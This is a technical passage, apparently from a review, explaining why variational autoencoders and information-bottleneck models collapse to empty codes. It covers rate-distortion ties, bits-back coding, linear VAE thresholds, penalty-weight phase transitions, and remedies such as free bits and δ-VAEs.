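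Something besides the ideal ELBO favours low rates. If the tie were perfect, training from different random starting points should have ended at different rates, but dozens of starting points gave essentially the same results. At rates above 0.5 nats, the second objective equals D + R − 0.5, which is also constant along the diagonal line, yet training with it ended at the low end of the tied range.

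Alemi and colleagues ran a more realistic test, training 12 architectures on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with every pixel either black or white. The best total over 209 runs was 80.2 nats per image, at a rate of zero. The table shows results for one architecture with a simple encoder, a flexible prior and a PixelCNN++ decoder, which, like PixelCNN, can bypass the code.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Total | Reconstructions |
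|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input; an 8 came back as a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, other details vary |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | Same digit in the same style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | Nearly exact, pixel by pixel |

The total differs by only 0.3 nats between the first two rows. But 6.2 nats can distinguish about 490 equally likely alternatives, enough to specify which digit the decoder should draw and roughly how. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, 14 models had totals between 90.4 and 91.2 nats but rates from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

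The entropy of the images is at most 80.2 nats, and a code can't hold more information about an image than that. With the very low penalty in the bottom row, at least 75 of the 156 nats must therefore be mismatch with the prior. New images generated from the prior looked poor because of this mismatch, which gave the decoder codes unlike those it had seen in training.

The second row, from a run that used KL annealing, is close to what most VAE users want, but it was hard to obtain. According to the paper's main text, only one of the 12 architectures trained at β = 1 kept the digit's identity while varying its style, and according to the appendix, none did.

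### The cost of an inexact encoder

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, explain why an empty code wins such close contests. They use an idea from data compression called bits-back coding. A sender wants to transmit x to a receiver who has the same encoder, decoder and prior:

1. The sender draws a code z from q(z|x) and transmits it, at a cost of −log p(z).
2. The sender transmits x itself with the help of z, at a cost of −log p(x|z).
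3. The receiver now has x, can run the encoder, and therefore knows the distribution from which the sender drew z. The sender could have used that draw to carry part of another message, which the receiver can now recover. On average this refunds the entropy of q(z|x).

The net cost is E[log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log p(x|z)], which is exactly the negative ELBO. In terms of the true posterior p(z|x), the same cost is:

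cost = E[−log p(x)] + E[D_KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x))]

The first term is at least H. The second is an extra charge whenever the encoder fails to match the true posterior.

Suppose the true posterior over two coordinates is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, but the encoder treats the coordinates as independent, as encoders usually do. Even the best such encoder leaves a gap of 0.51 nats between the training objective and log p(x) for every example. If the decoder stops using the code, the true posterior is the prior, which the encoder can match exactly, so the gap disappears. Using the code therefore raises the objective only if it improves log p(x) by more than the gap.

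Chen and colleagues conclude that for most practical VAEs with a sufficiently powerful decoder, the code should stay empty even if optimisation is perfect. More generally, the decoder models whatever it can by itself, and only the remainder goes into the code. They use this to control what the code contains, by designing decoders that can see only a small window of neighbouring pixels. Such a decoder can model texture by itself, so the code carries the overall shape of the objects. They still used annealing in their experiments, because the argument describes the optimum and training may not reach it.

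The results of He and colleagues on Yahoo data fit this account closely. In their best model, the code improved the estimated log p(x) by 1.3 nats per text over the plain language model, but the gap between the encoder and the true posterior was about 1.7 nats.

### A test with a tie built in

*Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) describes a problem in which the code can't improve the fit. Each datapoint is one of 10,000 equally likely symbols, so the lowest possible loss is ln 10,000, or about 9.21 nats, with or without a code. Models trained on the ordinary objective tended to reach this loss with almost no information in the code.

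They then added a reward for mutual information and recorded the best loss for each amount of information the code carried. In theory the loss should have stayed at 9.21, but it rose as the code carried more. Because this loss estimates −log p(x) rather than the ELBO, the rise shows that an inexact encoder makes the trained model itself worse, in addition to widening the gap between the ELBO and log p(x).

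If the bits-back account is right, using the code should add less to the loss when the bound on log p(x) is tighter. Melis and colleagues used bounds that average over several draws from the encoder instead of one. With 16 draws, the loss rose more slowly as the code carried more information, and with discrete codes it stayed almost flat. On sentences from the Penn Treebank, the larger of two models reached its best test loss with one draw, 4.429 nats per word, when the code was empty. With 16 draws, its best loss was 4.409 nats per word, and the code carried about 0.14 nats of information per word, or roughly 3 nats per sentence.

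Training also has a second reason to settle at a low rate, which would apply even if the encoder were exact. Drawing a code at random adds noise to training, and an empty code removes that noise as well as the gap. Two of their methods used the same one-draw bound but estimated its gradient differently, and the one with the noisier gradient had the steeper rise in loss. With discrete codes, going from 16 draws to 64 made the results much worse, although more draws tighten the bound.

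Melis and colleagues also prove a condition for a perfect model of the data to have an empty code: the decoder's formula must still be able to represent the data when the code is removed. A decoder that predicts each word from all the previous words meets this condition, since any distribution over sentences can be written in that form. The condition rules out a decoder that predicts every pixel independently given the code, because without the code it would treat the pixels of a photograph as unrelated. With enough capacity and good optimisation, a model of this second type shouldn't collapse completely.

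### Collapse in linear models

Collapse also occurs in models whose decoder is far too weak to model the data without the code. Lucas and colleagues studied a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. The decoder outputs Wz + μ and assumes Gaussian noise of variance s² in every dimension of the data. This model is equivalent to probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which Tipping and Bishop had already solved exactly.

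Take one principal direction of the data, in which the data have variance v. If the decoder has weight w in that direction, the model's variance there is w² + s². The likelihood is highest when the two variances match, so

w² = v − s²

When the data's variance v along a direction is smaller than the assumed observation noise s², the noise alone supplies more variance than the data have, so the best weight is zero and the coordinate collapses. When v is larger, the coordinate carries ½ ln(v/s²) nats. With s² = 1, directions with variances of 4, 2 and 0.5 would carry 0.69, 0.35 and 0 nats. With s² = 3, only the first would carry any information, 0.14 nats, so the assumed noise determines which dimensions collapse.

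Lucas and colleagues prove that in the linear VAE, the KL term, which often gets the blame for collapse, adds no local maxima that are absent from log p(x). If the columns of W are orthogonal, the true posterior has independent coordinates and the encoder can match it exactly, so the ELBO equals log p(x). Otherwise, a slight rotation towards orthogonality leaves log p(x) unchanged and improves the encoder's match, which raises the ELBO, so the point is not a maximum.

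At the optimum of a linear VAE, coordinates collapse if the noise is set too high, even though three proposed causes of collapse are absent. The rotation removes the extra code length from the bits-back argument, the encoder doesn't lag because it equals the true posterior, and the decoder doesn't have access to earlier parts of the data. So none of these factors is necessary for collapse.

A natural remedy is to train s² along with the other parameters. Its best value is the average variance of the directions that the code leaves out. With variances of 4, 2 and 0.5 and two coordinates, that is 0.5, so the code still uses both coordinates. Lucas and colleagues show that, apart from degenerate cases, the collapsed solutions are then saddle points, where training can still improve the objective by lowering s².

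Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, give the condition for any penalty weight. A coordinate collapses when

βs² ≥ v

so raising β has the same effect on collapse as raising the assumed noise. The variance of the prior makes no difference. They also prove that, for fixed noise, the fully collapsed solution is either the global optimum or a saddle point. A linear model can't get trapped in complete collapse while a better solution exists.

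Wang and Ziyin dispute the claim that learning the noise cures collapse, because for an ordinary VAE with β = 1 there are always some data on which complete collapse can still occur, such as data with the same variance in every direction. But noise alone describes such data as well as any linear code could, so for ordinary VAEs the objection is weaker than it sounds. Wang and Ziyin add that collapse of some coordinates may even help, because it removes weak directions that are mostly noise.

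### How far the linear results extend

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for non-linear VAEs with Gaussian noise. Under this criterion, the whole code collapses once βs² exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. For small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, that variance was 23.78, and the KL term reached zero at about that noise level. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the predicted threshold was β = 22.15, and a convolutional VAE collapsed near it.

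Their proof determines only whether a small change to the collapsed solution would improve the ELBO, so it can't rule out a better informative solution further away. It also assumes that the decoder's output can change in proportion to a small change in the code, which isn't true of some networks.

In *The Usual Suspects?*, Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019) construct such a case by adding one non-linear step to a linear decoder, a function that outputs zero until its input exceeds a small threshold. When the decoder's weights are near zero, raising them slightly barely changes the output, so it brings almost no benefit to offset the penalty for using the code. They prove that, however small the threshold, the fully collapsed solution is a local optimum for some datasets, even though another solution reconstructs the data perfectly. This remains true when the noise is learned. Wang and Ziyin's guarantee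 against getting trapped therefore no longer holds once the decoder has even this small non-linearity.

Dai and colleagues also describe a less artificial route to collapse, which begins with poor reconstruction. Very deep autoencoders are hard to train, so they often reconstruct badly even without a KL term. A VAE that learns its noise level then sets it high to account for the errors, and at high noise the KL term makes coordinates collapse.

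Lucas and colleagues tested their predictions on a non-linear VAE with 200 coordinates, trained on MNIST. They either kept the noise variance fixed or learned it from a given starting value. The table shows the negative ELBO on the training images and the share of coordinates that collapsed. A coordinate counts as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images.

| Noise variance at the start | Fixed: negative ELBO | Fixed: collapsed | Learned: negative ELBO | Learned: collapsed |
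|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,450 | 90% | 1,022 | 74% |
| 1 | 1,022 | 27% | 1,011 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 3,697 | 3% | 1,025 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 38,613 | 0% | 1,031 | 23% |

With fixed noise, more coordinates collapsed at higher noise levels, as in the linear theory. Preventing collapse altogether made the ELBO much worse. With learned noise, the final variance was between 1.18 and 1.32 in every row, so under the linear theory the share of collapsed coordinates should have been about the same, but it ranged from 23% to 74%. The final noise level therefore can't explain all of the collapse, and the history of training clearly matters in deep networks. In the model with the best ELBO, almost half of the coordinates had collapsed, so many of them were probably unnecessary.

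### Collapse as non-identifiability

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, leave the encoder out of the argument. They call a latent variable non-identifiable, for a given dataset and trained model, if p(x|z) is the same for every value of z. Their theorem states that the true posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. The proof needs only Bayes' rule:

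p(z|x) = p(z) · p(x|z) / p(x)

If p(x|z) doesn't vary with z, it equals its average over z, which is p(x). The fraction p(x|z)/p(x) is then 1, so the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the fraction is 1 for every z, so p(x|z) can't vary with z.

In one of their examples, the data come from two well-separated clusters, and a two-valued latent variable is meant to indicate the cluster. A flexible model can achieve the same likelihood by giving each value its own cluster or by letting both values generate the full mixture. In the second solution, the variable is non-identifiable and its posterior collapses. This is the same tie as in the rate-distortion diagram, but it arises without a KL penalty or an encoder.

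They also fitted a small probabilistic PCA model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that draws from the true posterior instead of approximating it with an encoder. As the noise rose, p(x|z) became flatter and the posterior moved towards the prior, and it had collapsed by a noise standard deviation of 1.5. This result agrees with Lucas and colleagues and rules out a faulty encoder as the cause of the collapse in that model.

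The theorem's "if and only if" is correct, but it only restates what an empty channel is from the decoder's side, which is that the output doesn't depend on the code. It doesn't explain why training arrives at such a decoder. It also doesn't cover a case that Wang and colleagues set aside, in which the true posterior is informative but the encoder outputs the prior anyway. This is what He and colleagues observed early in training on their synthetic data. The theorem applied only once the decoder had also stopped using the code.

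As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a decoder in which different codes always produce different distributions over the data. This rules out exact collapse, but the differences can still be tiny. On Yahoo, their model had an estimated mutual information of 1.1 nats, compared with 0.0 for a standard VAE and 0.4 for one with the aggressive encoder updates of He and colleagues. The extra information did little to improve the model of the text. Its log-likelihood was −519.5, hardly better than the standard VAE's −519.7 and slightly worse than the −518.6 from aggressive updates.

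### Which explanation applies to which model

Dai and colleagues distinguish collapse at the global optimum from collapse at a local optimum. What a change in the training procedure can achieve depends on which kind of collapse occurs.

| Situation | Status of the empty code | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder can model the data alone, and the encoder is exact | Tied with informative codes | Gradient noise and the path of training |
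| The decoder can model nearly everything alone, and the encoder is inexact | Often the optimum | Whether the code improves log p(x) by more than the encoder's gap |
| Gaussian decoder with fixed noise | Optimal for weak directions | βs² compared with the variance of the data |
| More coordinates than the data need | Optimal for the spare coordinates, and harmless | The structure of the data |
| Non-linear networks with a better informative solution | A local optimum at most | Starting point, annealing and the relative speed of the networks |

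For text, the second row gives the most convincing explanation. Words are discrete, so a text decoder has no Gaussian noise level to set, and the linear threshold doesn't carry over directly. The bits-back account still applies, and it also predicts that the result depends on the dataset. On Yahoo, using the code increased the KL term by more than it improved reconstruction, while on Yelp the improvement was slightly larger than the increase. Annealing and extra encoder updates could therefore improve the ELBO on Yelp, but on Yahoo they preserved a code that, if anything, lowered it.

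The lagging encoder and the vanishing gradients that Demisse describes apply mainly to the last row. They explain how a model can end up with an empty code when a better solution exists. They may also explain how collapse happens in the other rows, but there a faster encoder or a gentler start doesn't change which solution is best.

One way to tell the cases apart is to start ordinary training from a model that already uses its code. If the model keeps using the code and has a better ELBO than a collapsed model, the earlier collapse was a failure of optimisation. If the model collapses again, the initial lag can't be the whole explanation. Lucas and colleagues typically saw models collapse again when they restored the full penalty after annealing. But gradient noise could have pushed those models away from a good solution, so comparing ELBOs gives more direct evidence.

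## Why does changing the penalty weight switch between extremes?

For many ordinary tasks, no value of β lets a moderate amount of information through the channel, even with perfect optimisation, because of the shape of the trade-off itself. Lowering β when the channel is empty, or raising it when the channel carries too much, can therefore push the channel to the opposite extreme.

### Where a fixed price lands on the curve

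Suppose the code Z carries r nats about the input X. Let F(r) be the most information about the target Y that such a code can hold. The graph of F(r) against r is the bottleneck curve, and the information bottleneck objective becomes

F(r) − βr

On this graph, points with the same score lie along a line of slope β. Maximising the objective means sliding that line upwards to the last point where it still touches the curve. At that point, the curve's slope equals β. If the curve bends steadily, each value of β gives a different point.

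A straight stretch of curve has only one slope. When β is below that slope, the line last touches the stretch at its right-hand end, and when β is above it, at the left-hand end. When the two are equal, every point on the stretch is equally good. A fixed β can therefore single out either end but no point in between.

Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that the curve consists of two straight segments whenever the input determines the target. The input does determine the target in most classification datasets, because each image usually appears once, with one label. A code can't hold more information about the label than it holds about the input, or more than the label's entropy, H(Y). When the input determines the label, the curve reaches both limits. It rises by one nat for every nat the code holds about the input until the code is a complete copy of the label, then stays flat at H(Y).

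Every penalty weight β between 0 and 1 then gives the corner where the two stretches meet, and every β above 1 gives an empty channel. This is convenient for someone who wants exactly the corner, which keeps the whole label and discards everything irrelevant, since in theory almost any β below 1 will do. It is a problem for anyone who wants only part of the label to pass.

### One fair bit

Let the label be one fair bit, which the input determines. The channel passes the label with probability α and otherwise sends an erasure mark, so the receiver knows that nothing came through. On average the message carries α bits about the label. It also carries α bits about the input, because it depends on the input only through the label. The objective is

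α − βα = (1 − β)α

The best α is 1 when β is below 1 and 0 when β is above 1. At β = 1, every α scores zero. At β = 0.99, a full copy scores 0.01 and a half-open channel scores 0.005. Raising β by about 2%, to 1.01, changes those scores to −0.01 and −0.005, so the best choice switches from sending a full bit to sending nothing, which scores 0.

A few wrong or ambiguous labels don't rescue the middle settings. Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove an approximate version for targets that the input almost determines. Let ε be the total difference between the real joint distribution and one with a fixed target, which is twice the share of labels that differ. For any β between 0 and 1, the information in the best code then satisfies

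−γ/(1 − β) ≤ I(X;Z) − H(Y) ≤ γ/β, where γ = −3ε ln ε + 5ε ln K

and K is the number of classes. With ten equally common classes and 0.5% of labels changed, ε is 0.01 and γ is about 0.25 nats. At β = 0.5 the best code must carry between 1.8 and 2.8 nats, close to the 2.3 that the labels need. At β = 0.9 the upper limit is still about 2.6 nats, but the lower limit falls below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out an empty channel. With 20% of labels changed, γ exceeds the entropy of the labels, and the theorem can't rule out an empty channel at any price.

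Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the exact result on MNIST, using a classifier with a noisy two-unit hidden layer as the channel. They trained it 20 times at each value of β and kept the run with the best objective value. The linear penalty produced only three kinds of solution. With no penalty, the layer carried roughly 8 nats of information about the image, far more than is needed to identify the digit. With a small positive penalty, it carried 2.3 nats, and the ten digits formed ten compact clusters. With a large penalty, all the images fell into one cluster, and the layer carried no information about them.

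The theory's geometry correctly predicts a jump from ten clusters to one, but at β = 1 rather than the observed β ≈ 0.45. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical limits such as imperfect optimisation and errors in estimating the information. The difference matters to anyone choosing β to avoid the collapse to one cluster.

### Penalties that grow faster than the information

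In the one-bit example, each extra bit brings the same benefit and costs the same price, so if the first fraction of a bit is worth sending, so is the rest. A squared penalty changes this by making each further bit dearer than the last. The objective becomes

α − βα²

The score α − βα² has slope 1 − 2βα, which is zero at α = 1/(2β). At β = 1 the best channel is half open and scores 0.25, while silence and a full copy both score 0. At β = 2 the best channel is a quarter open, and for β of 0.5 or less it is fully open. Similarly, the best point on any bottleneck curve satisfies F′(r)/(2r) = β. Since F′(r) never increases with r, the left side always decreases, so each β has exactly one solution. One drawback is that the weight now depends on the unit, so a β chosen for bits has to be converted for nats.

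On MNIST, the squared penalty produced intermediate solutions. Kolchinsky and colleagues found ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.0. But the trained networks passed less information than the formula predicts. At β = 0.5 the optimum is 1 nat, but one of the three clusters held eight digits and the other two held one each, which comes to about 0.64 nats. At β = 2.0 the optimum is 0.25 nats, and the network passed no information.

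Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that squaring is one choice among many. Any penalty βu(r) can reach every point on the rising part of the curve, provided that u increases and is strictly convex, meaning that it gets steeper as r grows. They also show how to find the weight for a desired amount of information:

β = F′(r)/u′(r)

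When the input determines the label, F′(r) is 1 on the rising part of the curve, so the weight can be calculated before training. For example, with the exponential penalty u(r) = exp(r), a target of 1 bit requires β = 1/e, or about 0.37. If the labels are noisy, this calculation requires the shape of the curve, which is usually unknown.

Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues avoid this by using a very steep penalty centred on the desired amount r*, such as exp(200(r − r*)). On the rising part of a noise-free curve, the solution is r = r* − ln(200β)/200. With a target of 2 bits, β = 0.01 gives 1.997 bits and β = 100 gives 1.95, so a ten-thousandfold change in the weight shifts the result by less than 0.05 bits. They aimed for 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted into six types, and got roughly those amounts over a range of weights. Identifying one of six types takes at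 most 2.6 bits, so the TREC-6 target lies on the flat part of the curve. There the penalty only sets an upper limit, and reaching 16 bits is not evidence that the channel needed that much.

A penalty this steep acts almost like an explicit limit on the rate. Rate floors and automatic tuning of the weight also aim to hold the rate at a chosen level. With gentler convex penalties, Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues still saw performance jump as β rose. The jumps coincided with changes in the number of clusters, but they had no proof of why. One likely reason is that a network that sorts digits into separate clusters can carry only certain amounts of information, even if the ideal curve is continuous.

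### The right amount need not be a useful summary

The one-bit channel that is open half the time carries half a bit, and so does a channel that always sends the label but flips it 11% of the time. Both lie on the bottleneck curve, and any penalty on mutual information, squared or not, gives them the same score. But the first channel gives the receiver the correct label half the time and nothing otherwise, while the second always gives a label that has an 89% chance of being correct.

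Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that this happens everywhere on the rising part of the curve when the input fixes the target. For any amount of information in that range, a channel that randomly sends either a full copy of the target or nothing can achieve the best possible prediction. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A channel that gives the exact class some of the time and nothing otherwise does as well on the objective as one that merges border collies with golden retrievers and keeps both apart from teapots, even though the first channel hasn't found any similarity between dogs.

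Their MNIST network merged whole classes because its encoder, which only added a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to a deterministic output, couldn't produce such mixtures. The merged groups had no evident meaning. In the three-cluster solution, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β merged different digits. Since the digits are about equally common, any split into groups of eight, one and one gets nearly the same score.

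Penalizing the entropy of the message, H(Z), instead of its mutual information with the input rules out the random mixtures. The half-open channel sends one of three symbols with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, so its message has 1.5 bits of entropy but carries only half a bit of information about the label. Under this penalty, the best codes are fixed groupings of the classes. But entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so if the classes are equally common, pairing a border collie with a teapot incurs the same penalty as pairing it with a golden retriever. To get natural groups, the objective needs some measure of which confusions matter, which a penalty on the amount of information can't provide.

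### When noise in the target bends the curve

A linear penalty can produce intermediate amounts of information when the curve is strictly concave, meaning it has no straight stretches. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for strict concavity, which is that every target value has a nonzero probability for every input. Labels with random errors can meet this condition.

Return to the fair bit, but now let the recorded label be wrong with probability ρ. A classical result in information theory says that the best code for a given amount of information is the true bit, flipped at random with some probability q. The price that selects each q is the slope of the curve at that point:

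β = (1 − 2ρ) · ln[(1 − s)/s] / ln[(1 − q)/q], where s = ρ + q − 2ρq

The table shows the price for several amounts of information.

| Bits the code carries about the true label | Price, no label noise | Price, 1% of labels wrong | Price, 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.360 |
| 0.19 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.338 |
| 0.53 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.286 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 0.832 | 0.176 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.639 | 0.120 |

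With 20% noise, there is a usable range of penalty weights (β) to choose from. With 1% noise the curve is also strictly concave, but raising β from 0.942 to 0.960 is enough to cut the information through the channel from half a bit to almost nothing. So even when a smooth trade-off exists in theory, the range of β that produces it can be too narrow to find by trial and error.

The top row gives the penalty weight above which the best channel carries no information. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) studies this threshold for data in general. It puts the weight on prediction instead of compression, so its weight is the inverse of the one used here. In our convention, the threshold is the largest possible ratio of I(Y;Z) to I(X;Z), which is also the slope of the curve at the origin. For the noisy bit, it is (1 − 2ρ)².

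Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. Accuracy on the true labels stayed at the level of guessing until the weight on prediction passed 3.25, equivalent to a penalty weight of about 0.31 on information, and then rose sharply. The formula gives a prediction weight of 2.78, or a penalty weight of 0.36. On synthetic data with two well-separated clusters and the same noise, learning began at a prediction weight of 2.74. At 40% noise, it began at 24.7, close to the predicted 25. Smaller networks needed a larger prediction weight on MNIST. Wu and colleagues explain that being unable to separate the classes affects a network in the same way as having noisier labels.

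Accuracy can rise sharply without a jump in information. In the table, a code with 0.19 bits is the true label flipped 25% of the time, so a guess based on it is right 75% of the time. Lowering the penalty weight by about 6%, from 0.360 to 0.338, therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 75% even with an ideal, smooth curve.

### Several thresholds in one dataset

What a channel carries first as the price falls depends on the data. Wu and colleagues show that a group of inputs makes learning possible at a high price if it is large, if its labels are predictable and if those labels are rare elsewhere. For a group with probability p(Ω), the threshold price is at least

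[Σ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1] / [1/p(Ω) − 1]

For the group of true ones among the noisy zeros and ones, the numerator is (0.8² + 0.2²)/0.5 − 1 = 0.36 and the denominator is 1, so the penalty weight is again 0.36. A search across all ten MNIST digits for the group that becomes learnable first found the easily recognised digits.

The average amount of label noise is therefore a poor guide to the threshold. In the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, about 20% of the labels were again changed, but the estimated threshold for the penalty weight was 0.954 and the observed threshold was almost the same. The table of label errors suggests why the threshold was so high. Most mislabeled planes were labeled as ships, most mislabeled cars as trucks and most mislabeled cats as dogs, while fewer than 1% of labels crossed between vehicles and animals. A code that only separates vehicles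 from animals therefore predicts that part of the label almost perfectly, and this gain in prediction still outweighs the penalty at a weight near 1.

Wu and colleagues had to choose the starting point carefully to reach that threshold. When trained from scratch, the model learned nothing unless the penalty weight was below 0.4. They instead started with a weight of 0.01, raised it to the target over 10,000 steps and trained for 200,000 more, which is a form of KL annealing. These models stayed accurate at weights up to 0.954, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. Wu and colleagues prove that an empty code is always a stationary point of the objective, which means the gradient there is zero and can't move the model away. A similar problem might explain why the MNIST classifier of Kolchinsky and colleagues collapsed at a weight of 0.45 instead of 1.

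More thresholds follow the first. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) trained 251 CIFAR-10 models with the same label noise, at penalty weights from 1 down to 0.17. Accuracy and both mutual informations changed abruptly at several points. In their theory, a transition occurs when the current best code changes from a minimum of the loss to a saddle point, and the new code picks up the strongest relationship between input and label that the old one lacked.

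Their method estimates the transition points from a single trained classifier. It predicted nine transitions for CIFAR-10, one fewer than the number of classes, which they conjecture is the maximum. It located the start of learning and most of the early transitions but seemed to miss later ones. In a test with four MNIST digits and different label noise for each, the network learned the digits with cleaner labels first, as the theory predicts, but it learned the noisiest digit at a higher penalty weight than expected.

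Between transitions, the amount of information can still change smoothly. On CIFAR-10 it rose continuously as the price fell from 0.83 to 0.62. The clearest case is Gaussian data, for which Wu and Fischer cite an exact solution. If one direction of the input has correlation c with the target, it carries nothing until the price falls below c². Below that, it carries

½ ln[(1/β − 1) · c²/(1 − c²)]

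nats. With two directions whose correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, the thresholds are 0.81 and 0.25. At β = 0.5 the first carries 0.73 nats and the second nothing, while at β = 0.1 they carry 1.82 and 0.55 nats. So lowering the price gradually opens each direction in turn, strongest first, without a jump in the total.

The encoder can also bend the trade-off curve when the data do not. Suppose a VAE-style encoder has to send a noise-free fair bit as a Gaussian code with a standard normal prior. With means of ±0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the rate is 0.35 nats and the code holds 0.34 nats about the bit. With means of ±0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.32, the code holds nearly all of the bit's 0.69 nats, but the rate rises to 1.15 nats. The second half of the bit adds more than twice as much to the rate as the first, because two tight clusters match a normal prior poorly. This probably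 explains why the digit classifiers of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, which used this kind of rate, passed partial information under a linear penalty. Their smooth trade-off would then come from the encoder and prior, and a more flexible prior could remove it.

### Disentanglement scores that peak and collapse

In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) found a pattern of this kind in β-VAEs, whose coordinates are meant to track separate features. They trained the models on two sets of computer-generated shapes and one of real photographs, with β from 1 to 256 and ten runs per setting. They measured disentanglement with two standard scores, MIG and SAP. For each feature, such as an object's colour, both scores compare the coordinate that reveals the most about it with the one that reveals the second most, and a larger gap gives a higher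 score. On all three datasets, the scores peaked at intermediate β and then fell, most clearly on the photographs.

When the code is empty, no coordinate carries any information, so the gap and the score are both zero. A code that mixes every feature into every coordinate can also score near zero. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the code is tangled or empty, and raising β in response may make the problem worse.

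Vu and colleagues support this with a theorem about linear models with Gaussian data. If the decoder learns a full noise covariance, with a separate variance for every direction instead of one shared value, the code collapses completely for every β above 1. Their proof repeatedly applies the equations that a solution must satisfy and shows that each round shrinks the encoder's signal by roughly a factor of β. In simulations, the code collapsed just above β = 1 under both this procedure and ordinary gradient training.

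If a decoder can model Gaussian data perfectly without a code, the attainable solutions lie along the straight equal-ELBO line, where D + R is constant. The loss D + βR then equals a constant plus (β − 1)R, which is lowest at a rate of zero whenever β exceeds 1. Because the linear VAEs discussed earlier had a single noise level for all directions, their decoders could not model the data perfectly without a code, and each direction had its own threshold.

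For the same reason, the theorem doesn't fully explain the results on images. Those VAEs predicted each pixel independently, so they needed the code, and their scores declined gradually instead of dropping at β = 1. A series of thresholds, with weaker features dropping out as β rises, would fit the gradual decline better, but Vu and colleagues did not test for this.

Their remedy adds λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss. They trained ordinary β-VAEs for 150,000 steps and then continued for 50,000 with the extra term. At large β, a positive λ improved both the reconstructions and the disentanglement scores. They describe the method as separating the pressure towards independent coordinates from the loss of information. That is only partly right, because in a model with fixed Gaussian noise of variance s², the distortion is already proportional to the squared error, and the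 new loss has the same solutions as an ordinary β-VAE with weight

β/(1 + 2λs²)

With s² = 1 and λ = 4, a nominal β of 8 has an effective value of 0.89. The extra term does more than lower the effective β when the decoder learns its noise level, because it keeps rewarding accurate reconstruction even after the decoder has raised that level to account for its errors. On images, where the distortion was not a squared error, part of the improvement may still come from a weaker penalty on information.

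## Can the amount of information be held at a chosen level?

Because a fixed penalty per nat tends to leave a channel empty or full, several methods try to set the amount of information more directly. Most of them keep the KL term above zero, but that doesn't guarantee that the decoder can learn anything about the input from the code. In one comparison, a method hit its target rate exactly while its code carried no measurable information.

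### Free bits: no charge below a threshold

Diederik Kingma and colleagues proposed free bits in 2016. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away*, write its loss as

D + Σ max(λ, KLᵢ)

where KLᵢ is the KL term of coordinate i and λ is the threshold. While KLᵢ is below λ, the maximum is a constant with no gradient, so only the reconstruction loss moves that coordinate. Above λ, each nat adds to the loss as usual. Another version applies a single threshold to the total.

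In the earlier example of ten equally likely digits, the entropy is 2.30 nats. With a penalty weight of 2, the plain penalty gives an empty code a loss of 2.30, a code for odd or even a loss of 3.00 and a full copy a loss of 4.61, so the empty code is best. A threshold of 0.69 nats on the total raises the empty code's loss to 3.69 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the odd-or-even code becomes the best of the three. At a penalty weight of 1, the threshold rules out codes below 0.69 nats but leaves all the others tied.

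The drawback of free bits is that the KL gradient switches abruptly between zero and full strength at the threshold. Chen and colleagues reported that this makes training difficult, and Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) later had the same trouble on CIFAR-10 in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*. Free bits also can't revive a coordinate that the decoder already ignores, because the KL term has no gradient below the threshold and the reconstruction term has none for an ignored coordinate.

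On the Yahoo texts, free bits raised the KL term from 0 to 4.1 nats, but the test loss rose from 328.6 to 331.0. When Zhu and colleagues started from an encoder pretrained as an ordinary autoencoder, the same threshold gave a KL term of 8.1 and a loss of 326.2, though training took about twice as long. The encoder's starting weights therefore seem to explain much of the poor first result.

### δ-VAEs: a prior the encoder cannot match

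Razavi and colleagues keep the ordinary ELBO and choose the encoder and prior so that the KL term can't fall below a level δ, which they call the committed rate. Their main version uses a sequence of codes, one for each row of an image or each token of a text. The prior ties neighbouring codes together:

zₜ = αzₜ₋₁ + noise

The encoder treats the codes as independent. An independent distribution can't equal a correlated one, so for n steps with one coordinate each,

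KL ≥ ½[(n − 2) ln(1 + α²) − ln(1 − α²)]

With 32 steps and α = 0.5, the minimum is 3.5 nats. To get a particular δ, one solves for α.

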